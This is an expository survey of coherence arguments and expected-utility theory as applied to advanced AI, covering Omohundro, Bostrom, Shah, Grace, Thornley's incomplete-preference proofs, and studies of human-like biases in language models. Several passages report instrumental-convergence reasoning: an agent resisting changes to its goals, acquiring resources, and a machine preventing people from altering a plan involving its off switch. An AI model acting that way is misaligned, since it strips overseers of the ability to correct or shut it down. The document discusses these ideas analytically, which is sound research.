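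In his Stanford talk, Omohundro had already applied the same reasoning to the inside of a machine. He argues that a self-improving system should divide each resource among its parts so that a little more would be equally useful to every part. Suppose two programs share 100 units of memory. With m units, the first takes 900/m seconds to run and the second takes 100/m. If each gets 50 units, they take 18 and 2 seconds, or 20 in total. If the first gets 75 and the second 25, they take 12 and 4 seconds, or 16 in total. Moving memory either way from there would increase the total. A machine that divides its memory badly is in Robert's position, and loses time even if it never trades with anyone.

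The principle also applies to thinking. A system could think about what to do, then about how to think about it, and so on without end. Omohundro argues that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further, and an efficient system then acts. This idea is close to what psychologists later called resource rationality, except that his system can redesign the way it thinks.

### Losing by misjudging chances

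So far, Robert knows what each treatment will achieve. To justify maximizing expected utility, Yudkowsky also has to show why an agent should weight uncertain results by probabilities that obey the usual rules of probability.

Suppose someone weighs heads at 0.6 and tails at 0.7, although a coin can land only one way. He would give up an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 of an apple on either result, because he values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. He is certain to lose a fifth of an apple on the trade. If his weights added up to less than 1, he could refuse a trade that was certain to leave him with more apples.

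The certainty effect can also lead to a loss. Yudkowsky's example has prizes in the millions, but it works equally well with Kahneman and Tversky's smaller sums. Suppose a player has a 25% chance of reaching the second round of a game. There, she gets 3,000 if a switch is at A, or an 80% chance of 4,000 if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the first round, A gives her a 25% chance of 3,000 and B a 20% chance of 4,000. Like most people, she prefers B, so she pays a cent to move the switch there. If she reaches the second round, she prefers the certain 3,000 and pays another cent to move it back. She is then two cents worse off than if she had left the switch at A, or one cent worse off if she never reaches the second round.

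She might reply that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that people can care about such feelings, and that this does not fit expected utility theory, in which probabilities serve only to weight outcomes, not as something to enjoy. But he doubts that a minute of relief is worth giving up a large prize she would otherwise have preferred to try for.

These examples do not prove the claim, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that they are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He refers readers to results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the mathematics. Roughly, the theorem shows that a rule for acting on observations either matches what an agent would do by updating some initial set of probabilities, or does worse than another rule that matches such an agent. A review posted under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* stresses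 that the essay does not rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, though many readers assume it does. A later critique, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes whether any theorem supports the argument.

### What one can predict without knowing the goals

The hospital example does not determine what Robert should care about. Bostrom generalizes this separation between ability and goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligent mind might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

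Some philosophers would deny that such a mind was fully rational. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day, which Parfit considered irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants, and that skill is what matters for predicting his behaviour.

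The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that strange goals are likely. But it does mean we can't predict what a capable mind would want by assuming that it shares the interests of intelligent people. Bostrom suggests three other ways to predict its goals. If its designers are competent, it will have the goals they gave it. If it began as an emulation of a person, it may have inherited that person's goals, though copying or enhancement could have corrupted them. And if we know nothing about its final goals, we can ask what would be useful for almost any goal.

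Bostrom thinks such an agent will usually have reason to stay in existence, keep its present final goals, improve its thinking and technology, and acquire resources. A mind that wanted to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. It would also have reason to resist anyone who wanted to change its goal, because with a different goal it would calculate fewer digits. This implies that such an agent's goals would be highly coherent over time. People often let their goals drift, as when someone who doesn't care for children decides to have one and expects to love it. Bostrom suggests that humans may tolerate this partly because they don't know exactly what their final goals are.

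Most of these predictions don't require the mind to maximise expected utility exactly. A person with thoroughly inconsistent preferences still has reason to want money, because it is useful for most of the things she might choose. But some do depend on maximisation. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again to be slightly more certain that there were 32. A maximiser with nothing better to do would keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks, however small the gain. An agent that satisfices, as Simon's house seller does, could stop at 32.

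Bostrom was also less confident than Omohundro that capable agents would correct all their inconsistencies. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, may lose little by keeping some incoherent beliefs, and it avoids the effort of fixing them. An agent can even have reasons to become less intelligent. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

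Robert can't avoid his losses in the hospital example by refusing to bet, which answers part of this objection. But Bostrom is right about faults that seldom matter. His position and Omohundro's are closer than they seem, because Omohundro also expected a system to make only the repairs that were worth the resources they took. Neither measured how many faults would remain in a typical capable mind, and the argument alone can't settle that.

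### Three conclusions that need different premises

People who accept the coherence argument often conclude that very capable minds will look coherent to us, that we can represent them as maximising expected utility, and that they will contain an explicit utility function. Someone could accept one of these conclusions and reject the others.

The least demanding claim is that a mind will look coherent to people. It requires that inconsistencies lead to real losses, and that the mind, its developers or a training process find and remove all the inconsistencies people could predict. The mind can still have any number of flaws too subtle for people to find.

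A mind can be represented as a maximiser only if all its choices, including those no human will ever examine, fit some utility function and some set of probabilities. This requires both a theorem connecting the absence of waste to expected utility and the removal of every inconsistency, not only the visible ones. If Camara is right that exact maximisation is often intractable, no finite mind could maximise exactly in every kind of decision. At most, it could approximate maximisation well where decisions matter and the calculations are manageable.

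The examples about waste cannot show that a system will have an explicit utility function, because that prediction concerns its internal structure. Robert can behave as if he had a price per life without having one in mind. Omohundro therefore gives a separate argument, based on self-modification. A system's designers may have left its goals buried in complicated code. If the system expects later versions of itself to make further changes, it needs to make its present goals clear so that those changes will serve them. Otherwise an accident or a malicious suggestion might give a system that loves books the goal of burning them. A system with several goals, such as playing both chess and draughts, also has to decide how much each one matters.

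Once a self-improving system has written down its utility function, it will normally protect that function, though Omohundro allows a few exceptions. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the system might delete parts it never expects to use. It might also add a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter attacks.

This argument is ingenious, but it makes the strongest assumptions of the three. A system could protect its goals without writing them down as a function. It could instead keep an unedited copy of itself to judge each proposed change, as an emulation's operators might. Some goals may be hard to state exactly, and a system that wrote down a simplified version and followed it could lose much of what it had cared about. Whether writing goals down is safer than relying on a trusted copy seems to depend on the system and its goals.

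All three conclusions also assume a mind that already cares about outcomes. Omohundro includes this in his definition of an intelligent system, and Yudkowsky states that he has not proved that Robert must want to save lives. Without that assumption, it is hard to call anything a waste. As AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up where she started, but she may have wanted to visit Paris. A program that rates chess positions on request could become far better at chess than any human and still have no preference about what happens afterwards.

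## Whether the theorems support that argument, 2018 to 2024

From 2018, critics of the coherence argument disputed both its assumption that a capable mind will care about outcomes and the mathematics meant to connect avoiding waste with maximising expected utility. Several worked on AI safety, and some thought people probably would build machines that pursue goals, but they argued that the theorems did not show that capable machines would do so.

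### A creature that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function. Picture a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Suppose we know what it would do after every possible history of the world, and we give it this utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the creature would do a after history h, and 0 if it would not

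If it twitches left, then right, then right again, it scores 1 each time and 3 in all. No other sequence of three movements scores as much. The creature maximises U perfectly, although it isn't trying to achieve anything.

The recipe needs a small change if the creature's movements affect how long it lasts. Suppose its usual third twitch breaks it, whereas a different first twitch would keep it going for ten moves. The different twitch would score 0, but the creature could then score 1 on each of the other nine moves by doing what it would normally do from there. Its total would be 9, compared with 3 for its usual behaviour. The recipe should therefore give 0 for every move after the creature first departs from its usual behaviour.

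Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't rule this creature out. They are mostly about lotteries, so in a world without chance they require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If an outcome is a whole history, no outcome comes up twice, so someone who picks an apple over a banana on Monday, a banana over a cherry on Tuesday and a cherry over an apple on Wednesday may just have tastes that depend on the day. Gustafsson's rule about which outcomes count as different would rule out many such explanations, but it is not one of the axioms.

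Allowing only utility functions that depend on the state of the world at a single moment would exclude too many goals. A chess player who wants to win without cheating, for example, cares how the final position came about, which can't be determined from the board alone.

Shah's other examples include a program that always picks the option labelled "A". No trader can exploit it, because it has no preference for keeping anything. He added that it could even be intelligent, in that part of it might predict the future very accurately without affecting what it did. He agreed that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about builders that can't be derived from the axioms.

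*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Part of that connection may be that real minds have to be compact. A creature that can observe any of ten things at each step has 10⁸⁰ possible histories after 80 steps, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. No mind could store a separate, arbitrary response to each history, so real minds have to generate their behaviour from something much smaller, which could be a simple goal. But it could also be a random number generator wired to some motors, so compactness alone doesn't imply that a mind has goals.

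### Pressure on a mind that already wants something

Katja Grace, replying to Shah for AI Impacts in 2021, thought he had applied the wrong test, because coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Explaining a mind's behaviour as coherent also does not show that the mind is free of conflict.

Suppose a digital assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evenings only, when she could have had the ordinary membership for $5. If the assistant really wants its owner to have money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting at least $52 a year by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, even though an observer can always say that it wanted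 exactly this sequence of purchases.

Grace compares this with two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happy to sit there. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but only the second is likely to drive off soon.

Grace expects a mind that resolves its conflicts to end up with values close to those it started with. If it values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to develop a strong desire to make some particular series of trades. Resolving its conflicts also makes it more effective, just as a company gets more done under one chief executive than under three who take turns reversing each other's policies. So a mind under pressure to become coherent will usually also pursue its goals more forcefully. These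 are guesses, as she acknowledges, but they seem sensible.

She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still show the certainty effect after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure evidently hasn't been overwhelming for us. It may not act at all on something without preferences, or on a mind whose preferences are strange but consistent. A machine that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days has no inconsistency to correct. Its owner might still think it needs correcting if it paid $15 for a red ball on a Tuesday, just after she had refused to pay $13 for one.

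In the discussion that followed, Shah and Grace agreed on most of this. Shah accepted that a mind with weak, conflicting goals may have reason to turn them into strong ones, but denied that mathematics shows an intelligent mind must have goals in the first place. In a summary the following month, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace granted that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and does not logically require goals.

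In 2026 a defender of the coherence argument tried to fill that gap by appealing to training. Developers often train AI systems by scoring the results of what they do. A system that goes round in circles scores badly, and so does one that prefers histories in which it goes round in circles. Training should remove both and leave systems that care about results. This is a good argument, but it takes the missing premise from facts about how people make machines, so it doesn't apply to emulations, which would get their wants from a human brain. It also leaves room for preferences about conduct. If developers reward a trading program for profit and penalise it for lying, it may give up some profitable lies, and doing so doesn't let anyone exploit it.

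In a comment on the AI Impacts article, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Grace had left out what he thought was the hardest part, since nobody has a good account of what a preference inside a mind is, apart from the behaviour it produces. He compared utility with the health points of computer game characters, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they take enough damage. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory like that would be a big advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that someone who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. If the comparison holds, expected utility could be a poor guide to how a capable mind works even if it predicts fairly well what that mind will achieve.

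### Momentum or fitness

Ngo had described a more general version of this worry in 2018, using the name "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation, but biologists can't write one that calculates an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

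People who hold this belief tend to find it natural to think that there is one ideal way to make decisions, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they never lead to a loss. Ngo didn't claim that all such ideas were false, but he thought we should be less confident in a neat theory because human and animal minds are messy, and so are artificial neural networks, the closest copies anyone has made.

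The disagreement arose when Ngo told a friend that he could accept some contradictions among his moral preferences. The friend replied that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thought processes if he were much more intelligent and ran on a far larger brain. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind might still be an odd patchwork, as humans are, and that there might be no single correct way to scale him up. That seems a fair point about augmented humans. If one surgeon strengthened Ngo's intuitions and another strengthened his ability to argue himself out of them, the two resulting successors could disagree with each other.

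Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, defended the search for a simple theory. She pointed out that biologists study fitness mathematically by treating it as an expected number of descendants. She also argued that a theory of intelligence wouldn't have to describe any particular brain, just as the physics of planets can tell us which continent shapes are possible and likely without giving a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy thinks rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because we need it to work out which physics is correct.

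Another participant objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two square tables of numbers, with n rows each, takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one about n^2.4. With 1,000 rows, and ignoring overheads, the three methods take about a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps. Kosoy replied that there is probably either a best possible exponent or an endless series of increasingly complicated improvements, and that mathematicians could understand which was true even if they couldn't write down every algorithm.

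She seems right that such a theory could exist, but it might help the coherence argument less than one would hope. Population geneticists can calculate how fast a useful gene will spread, but they can't use those equations to predict whether a bird will attack its reflection in a bumper. Similarly, a theory could be exactly right about unlimited intelligence and reveal little about a mind merely a thousand times more capable than ours. Ngo later saw this as the core of the dispute. Kosoy doesn't think von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions are good enough for studying minds that pursue goals.

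### What the theorems establish

The coherence argument requires a theorem stating that any agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that people had cited in support of the coherence argument and concluded that there is no theorem of the kind the argument requires.

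| Result | What it establishes | What the coherence argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | A reason to think that breaking the axioms leads to losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | Any restriction on preferences |
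| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any restriction on preferences, and a link to losses |
| Complete class theorem | A rule for acting on observations escapes domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to think that preferences are complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, and Yudkowsky had referred his readers to it. But it assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can already rank its options, so it can't show that a capable agent must be able to. Omohundro had claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, he too overlooked completeness.

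A money-pump argument can be persuasive without being a theorem, but it then depends on assumptions about how the agent will behave. Thornley thinks one of these assumptions is probably false in the money-pump argument for completeness.

### An agent that cannot rank everything

A woman with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo might prefer neither. If she were indifferent between them, as she would be between two equal sums of money, any small improvement to one job, such as an extra dollar of pay, would make her prefer it. But an extra $100 a year in Lisbon might still leave her without a preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and anyone who has one has incomplete preferences. Simon's job-seeker, who had no common measure for salary, climate and prestige, is in the same position.

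Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes one way such gaps can arise. A person may consider several utility functions reasonable, and when they conflict she reaches no final judgment. This could easily happen to a very intelligent person, who may see the merits of more utility functions.

No single utility function can describe the woman's preferences. Let A-minus be the Lisbon job with $100 a year less pay. She prefers A to A-minus but can't rank either against B. If having no preference between two jobs meant they had equal utility, A and A-minus would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, although she prefers A.

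This seems to leave her open to a money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The woman holds A, and someone offers to swap it for B. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer A. Then someone offers her A-minus for B, and she may accept that too. She is now $100 a year worse off than if she had kept A. If she tossed a coin over each swap, this would happen a quarter of the time.

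Her preferences allow this loss but don't require it, unlike those of the academic whom the dean charged $20 a swap. She can avoid it by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A for B, she refuses A-minus and keeps B. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A-minus to B.

Suppose that, in another case, the rule forbids B because she has turned down something better, and leaves her only C, which she likes even less than B. Both are worse than what she turned down, so she would not have turned it down if she had known that they would be her only choices. If she didn't know, she ended up with C because she lacked information, not because of her preferences. Thornley's proof assumes that she knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them, and that her strict preferences are transitive.

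The rule does require her to remember what she has turned down. When choosing between B and A-minus, she will always keep B if she has turned down A, but might take either if she hasn't. Someone who knew only her current options would find her erratic. A mind like hers could be impossible to exploit and still differ from the ideal rational agent.

Some framing effects may be rational when preferences are incomplete. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that the principle that wording should not affect choice presupposes complete preferences. A patient who is torn between surgery and radiation might choose based on the wording without contradicting herself. But if she would pay extra for surgery under one description and pay extra to avoid it under the other, she has a strict preference each time, and the two conflict.

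### Whether such a mind would fill its gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that a mind with gaps does lose something, because it could do better by committing itself in advance. Wentworth had written the opposite four years earlier, and changed his mind after Nate Soares argued against him. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell use themselves as the example. They share a pizza and have the following utilities for three toppings:

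| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David share a pizza, and either can veto an offer to swap it for another. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom.

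They could agree to give up some of these vetoes. Suppose that over 100 evenings they would normally have mushroom 40 times, anchovy 40 times and pepperoni 20 times. John lets 20 of the mushroom pizzas become anchovy, and David lets 20 of the anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They now have mushroom 20 times, anchovy 40 times and pepperoni 40 times. John's total utility rises from 180 to 200 and David's from 200 to 220.

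The two concessions have to balance. If David's concession turned 40 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni while John's turned only 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, David's total would fall to 180. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have them draw lots to decide who gives up which veto, with the odds set so that they expect to eat as much anchovy as before.

A single mind with gaps in its preferences resembles a committee whose members must all agree. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a mind would tend to make commitments of this kind until its choices maximised a utility function, though chance might determine which one.

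In his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the loss on a bad decision rule, under which John and David judge each swap separately and refuse any that either dislikes. They could instead consider every available sequence of swaps and rule out only those ending in a pizza they both liked less than another they could get. Then, if they had mushroom and knew they could later swap anchovy for pepperoni, they would accept the anchovy. They would need no contract, and on another evening they could still be unable to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

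If they didn't know about the later swap, they would keep the mushroom and miss out. But they wouldn't know what they had missed, so the experience would give them no reason to change.

Thornley allows that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might fill the gaps of a short-sighted agent. Even then, it depends on what the agent will face. Suppose it has to choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would have led to a later offer of an improved A, so choosing A was a mistake. The other half, choosing A would have led to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of making a mistake is:

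0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

This is the same for every p, so the designer can't reduce it by settling the choice in advance. If the improved A is on offer 60% of the time, an agent that always chooses B makes a mistake only 40% of the time. Doing better requires foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid these losses without filling its gaps.

This allowance seems important because artificial systems get many of their preferences through training, and training may well complete preferences that a far-sighted agent would have had no reason to complete itself.

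*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, also from 2023, contains formal proofs that support Thornley. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every sure loss and take every sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. To do this, the agent looks ahead, rules out any plan that is worse than another plan available now or earlier, and chooses freely among the rest. The article also considers whether these choices would gradually lead the agent to act as if its preferences were complete. That can happen to some extent if the agent meets options it had never imagined, but there is a limit. Suppose all the jobs on offer are in Lisbon or Oslo, and the woman can rank jobs within each city by salary but can't compare the cities. However many offers she has had, she can still choose freely between the best job in Lisbon and the best in Oslo.

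When the agent knows its options from the start, the article relies on a conceptual argument. A mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it chose freely and has not acquired a preference for hay on the way.

A critic replied under the article that this only moves the completion to the beginning, since the mule acts from its first step as if it preferred hay. That would be a problem for Thornley, who wants to use gaps to design AI systems that let people switch them off. A machine might choose freely between a plan in which someone presses the off switch and one in which nobody does, and then prevent anyone from changing the plan it chose.

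How much this matters depends on what one can observe. Anyone watching a single mule sees an animal with a definite aim. But Shulman's operators could start a hundred copies of the woman from one saved state. If she has a preferential gap, some copies might go to Lisbon and others to Oslo, and an extra $100 a year in Lisbon need not change how many go to each city. If she is indifferent, the extra money should send them all to Lisbon. So an agent with a gap does behave differently from an ideal agent, although it may take many copies to detect the difference.

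### The costs of conforming

A mind might also have good reason to stay exploitable. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a simple argument for using expected utility theory to model advanced AI. Riley Harris, summarising the paper, divides the argument into three claims, all of which Bales considers false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how a maximiser will behave.

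The claim that AI will avoid exploitation is doubtful because conforming to the theory takes resources. Omohundro had in mind repairs that use resources only once, but some of the work of staying consistent recurs. Suppose an agent uses 0.01 units of resources on each decision to check that it fits with earlier ones, and that without the checks it would lose 50 units in one decision out of 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the checks use 100 units to save 50. Over 10 million decisions, both figures are a thousand times larger, so the checks still use twice as much as they save.

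Consistency can also save effort. An agent that ranks 1,000 options needs to store only one list, while an agent that decides separately between each pair has to store 499,500 choices. A utility function saves even more, because 1,000 numbers are enough to compare every lottery over those options. So a mind with limited memory might find it easier to be coherent, at least when its options are simple. When options can be combined in very many ways, Camara's results suggest that exact consistency may be infeasible.

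Shah's problem applies to the claim about prediction. If we know only that a mind maximises some utility function, we know almost nothing about what it will do. Bales recommends using several models and asking what goals a system is likely to have, though he doesn't conclude that expected utility is useless for thinking about AI.

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments also establish less than the coherence argument requires. He notes that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume complete preferences. If a mind's preferences are incomplete, someone would have to show that those arguments still work. His arguments are also about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction. A person can be irrational all her life if nothing makes her change, and the same might be true of a machine.

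The case against circular preferences is much stronger. Thornley's rule protects an agent that can't rank some of its options, but he assumes that its strict preferences are transitive. The proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* assume slightly less, but they also exclude any circle of preferences that contains a strict one. Neither result therefore applies to an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

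So the theorems don't show that every capable mind will end up maximising expected utility. The woman with two job offers doesn't, and she loses nothing by it. But minds that already want something do face pressure to get rid of inconsistencies that lead to losses they can recognise. That pressure could be strong enough to make very capable minds look coherent to us. Yudkowsky's prediction that people won't foresee such a mind's large mistakes is compatible with Thornley's example, because the woman never makes a large mistake. Nobody in this dispute measured how strong the pressure is, which depends on how often real minds face such losses and how much they must give up to avoid them.

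## Human biases in language models, 2022 to 2026

Psychologists can't yet test an emulation or a greatly augmented human, but since 2022 they have given language models the same problems they give to people. These systems never get tired or hungry, but they may have learned our errors from the human writing they were trained on. Because companies release models of very different sizes and abilities, researchers can check whether the errors become less common as capability grows.

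### Two early results

In 2022 the psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz treated OpenAI's GPT-3 as a participant in classic experiments. It did as well as people or better on many of the written problems, but small changes to a problem could make its answers badly wrong. This made it hard to tell whether GPT-3 had worked out its good answers or was drawing on similar problems in its training text.

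In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo budget choices about risk, time, food and sharing money with others, similar to those Choi and Kariv had given to Dutch households. The model's choices were more consistent than people's, though their consistency depended on how the researchers worded the options.

But the budget test doesn't check everything that expected utility theory requires, so a model could pass it and still switch between the safe option and the gamble in Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

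### Better beliefs and more human preferences

Bini and colleagues, whose latest draft dates from January 2026, looked for that kind of mistake in twelve models, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company's three were a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Each model answered sixteen classic questions, usually 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, and the other ten concerned beliefs and covered errors such as anchoring, overconfidence and ignoring base rates.

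They sorted the answers into three classes. A rational answer fits expected utility theory and the laws of probability, a human-like answer makes the same mistake most people make, and "other" covers everything else. In the 1979 problems, taking the safe option both times counts as rational, and switching from the sure 500 to the gamble counts as human-like. Gambling both times counts as "other", which is too strict because expected utility theory allows that too. But none of the four large models answered that way, so this doesn't affect their results.

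The table gives the share of human-like answers from the large models on the preference questions.

| What people tend to do | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe with gains and gamble over losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuse a fair-sized bet because losses loom larger than gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Give too much weight to very small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
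| Judge a choice in isolation from the rest of their money | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid bets with unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Become impatient when a reward is close | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The same models did much better on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five.

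The larger and newer models answered belief questions more rationally, but preference questions more like humans. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was mostly human-like on four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one.

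Across all four companies, the new large models were 41 percentage points more likely than the old ones to answer a belief question rationally, and 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. The large models were also 24 points more likely than small models of their own generation to answer belief questions rationally, and 33 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally. However, the rise in human-like preferences with size was not statistically reliable, so the evidence that larger models were less rational about preferences is stronger than the evidence that they were more human.

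With only six questions, one unusual question can also move the average a long way. The models disagree sharply on some of the questions. If any capable mind tended to acquire human-like preferences, one would expect GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were about equally capable, to agree more than they do.

The split has some independent support. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) describes a separate study of 18 biases by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues. In that study, GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 when a problem had an objective solution, but it showed stronger human biases when the answer was a matter of preference.

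The twelve models that Bini and colleagues studied all came out between 2022 and 2024. Developers have since released much stronger ones, many of which reason at length before they answer, so the trend may have changed direction.

### Problems the models may have read before

Kahneman and Tversky's problems appear in many textbooks, articles and lecture notes, which could distort the results. These texts usually give the correct answer to a famous problem about beliefs and explain why people get it wrong, but for a famous problem about preferences they usually report what most people chose. A model that simply remembered more of its training text would therefore become more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences, which is what Bini and colleagues found.

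Two of their other experiments make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In one, the researchers gave models a chart of 40 values from a random series and had them forecast the next ones. The researchers had generated the series themselves, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data.

Each value in the series kept some fraction of the previous value's distance from the average, plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.2 and the latest value is 50 above average, the best forecast for the next one is 10 above average. Someone who thinks the fraction is 0.6 will forecast 30 above. People tend to overestimate the fraction, especially when it is low. The models the study treats as smaller, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, made the same mistake. Their larger counterparts' forecasts were close to the best possible.

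In the other experiment, models looked at price charts for 1,000 shares and decided how much to invest in each. People invest more in a share when the most eye-catching days on its chart were good ones, and this generally affected the larger models' decisions more than the smaller models'. So the split between beliefs and preferences also appeared in tasks that have no textbook answer, although only six models could read charts.

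Even the large models did not have fully rational beliefs. Their forecasts for the next step were unbiased, but their forecasts for five steps ahead were biased in the same direction as people's. When the researchers told the models what type of process had generated the series, their next-step forecasts became biased too, although the same information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

### New stories about gains and losses

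Another way to avoid textbook answers is to write new problems, as Payne (2025) did in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* with stories about business, careers, sport and international crises. In each story, a model chose between 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points. All three options are worth 0.5 points on average. Each story had two versions, one about gaining points and the other about avoiding their loss.

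Payne tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The table shows how often they took the guaranteed 0.5 points.

| Story | When gaining | When losing |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

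Kahneman and Tversky's theory predicts that the models will take fewer safe options when they are losing. They did in the game and in two of the crises. The wording made little difference in the merger and the trade dispute, and the effect was reversed in the career story. Whatever the models learned from human writing seems to depend on the subject.

The championship game result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. In one version the teams are level, and in the other the model's team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who wants to win has good reason to protect a small lead and to take big risks when far behind, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason. In the 1979 problems, by contrast, both versions lead to the same final sums.

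Models that reasoned at length were no less sensitive to the wording than the others. If human-type errors came only from thinking too little, we would expect some difference. But the three options were equally good on average, so calculation could not identify a best one, and the experiment can't show whether longer reasoning would prevent a serious mistake.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, without any story. Both models always answered that the options were equally good, and Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language. This is plausible, but the o3 answers he quotes start from a formula that gives every point the same value, apparently because the problem included it. With the value of points already fixed, the models had no preference left for the wording to influence.

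Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models from eleven families on a single voting question. People who vote A always survive, while those who vote B die unless at least half of all voters choose B. One version of the question describes what will happen to "you", and the other describes when B voters will die and when everyone will live. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

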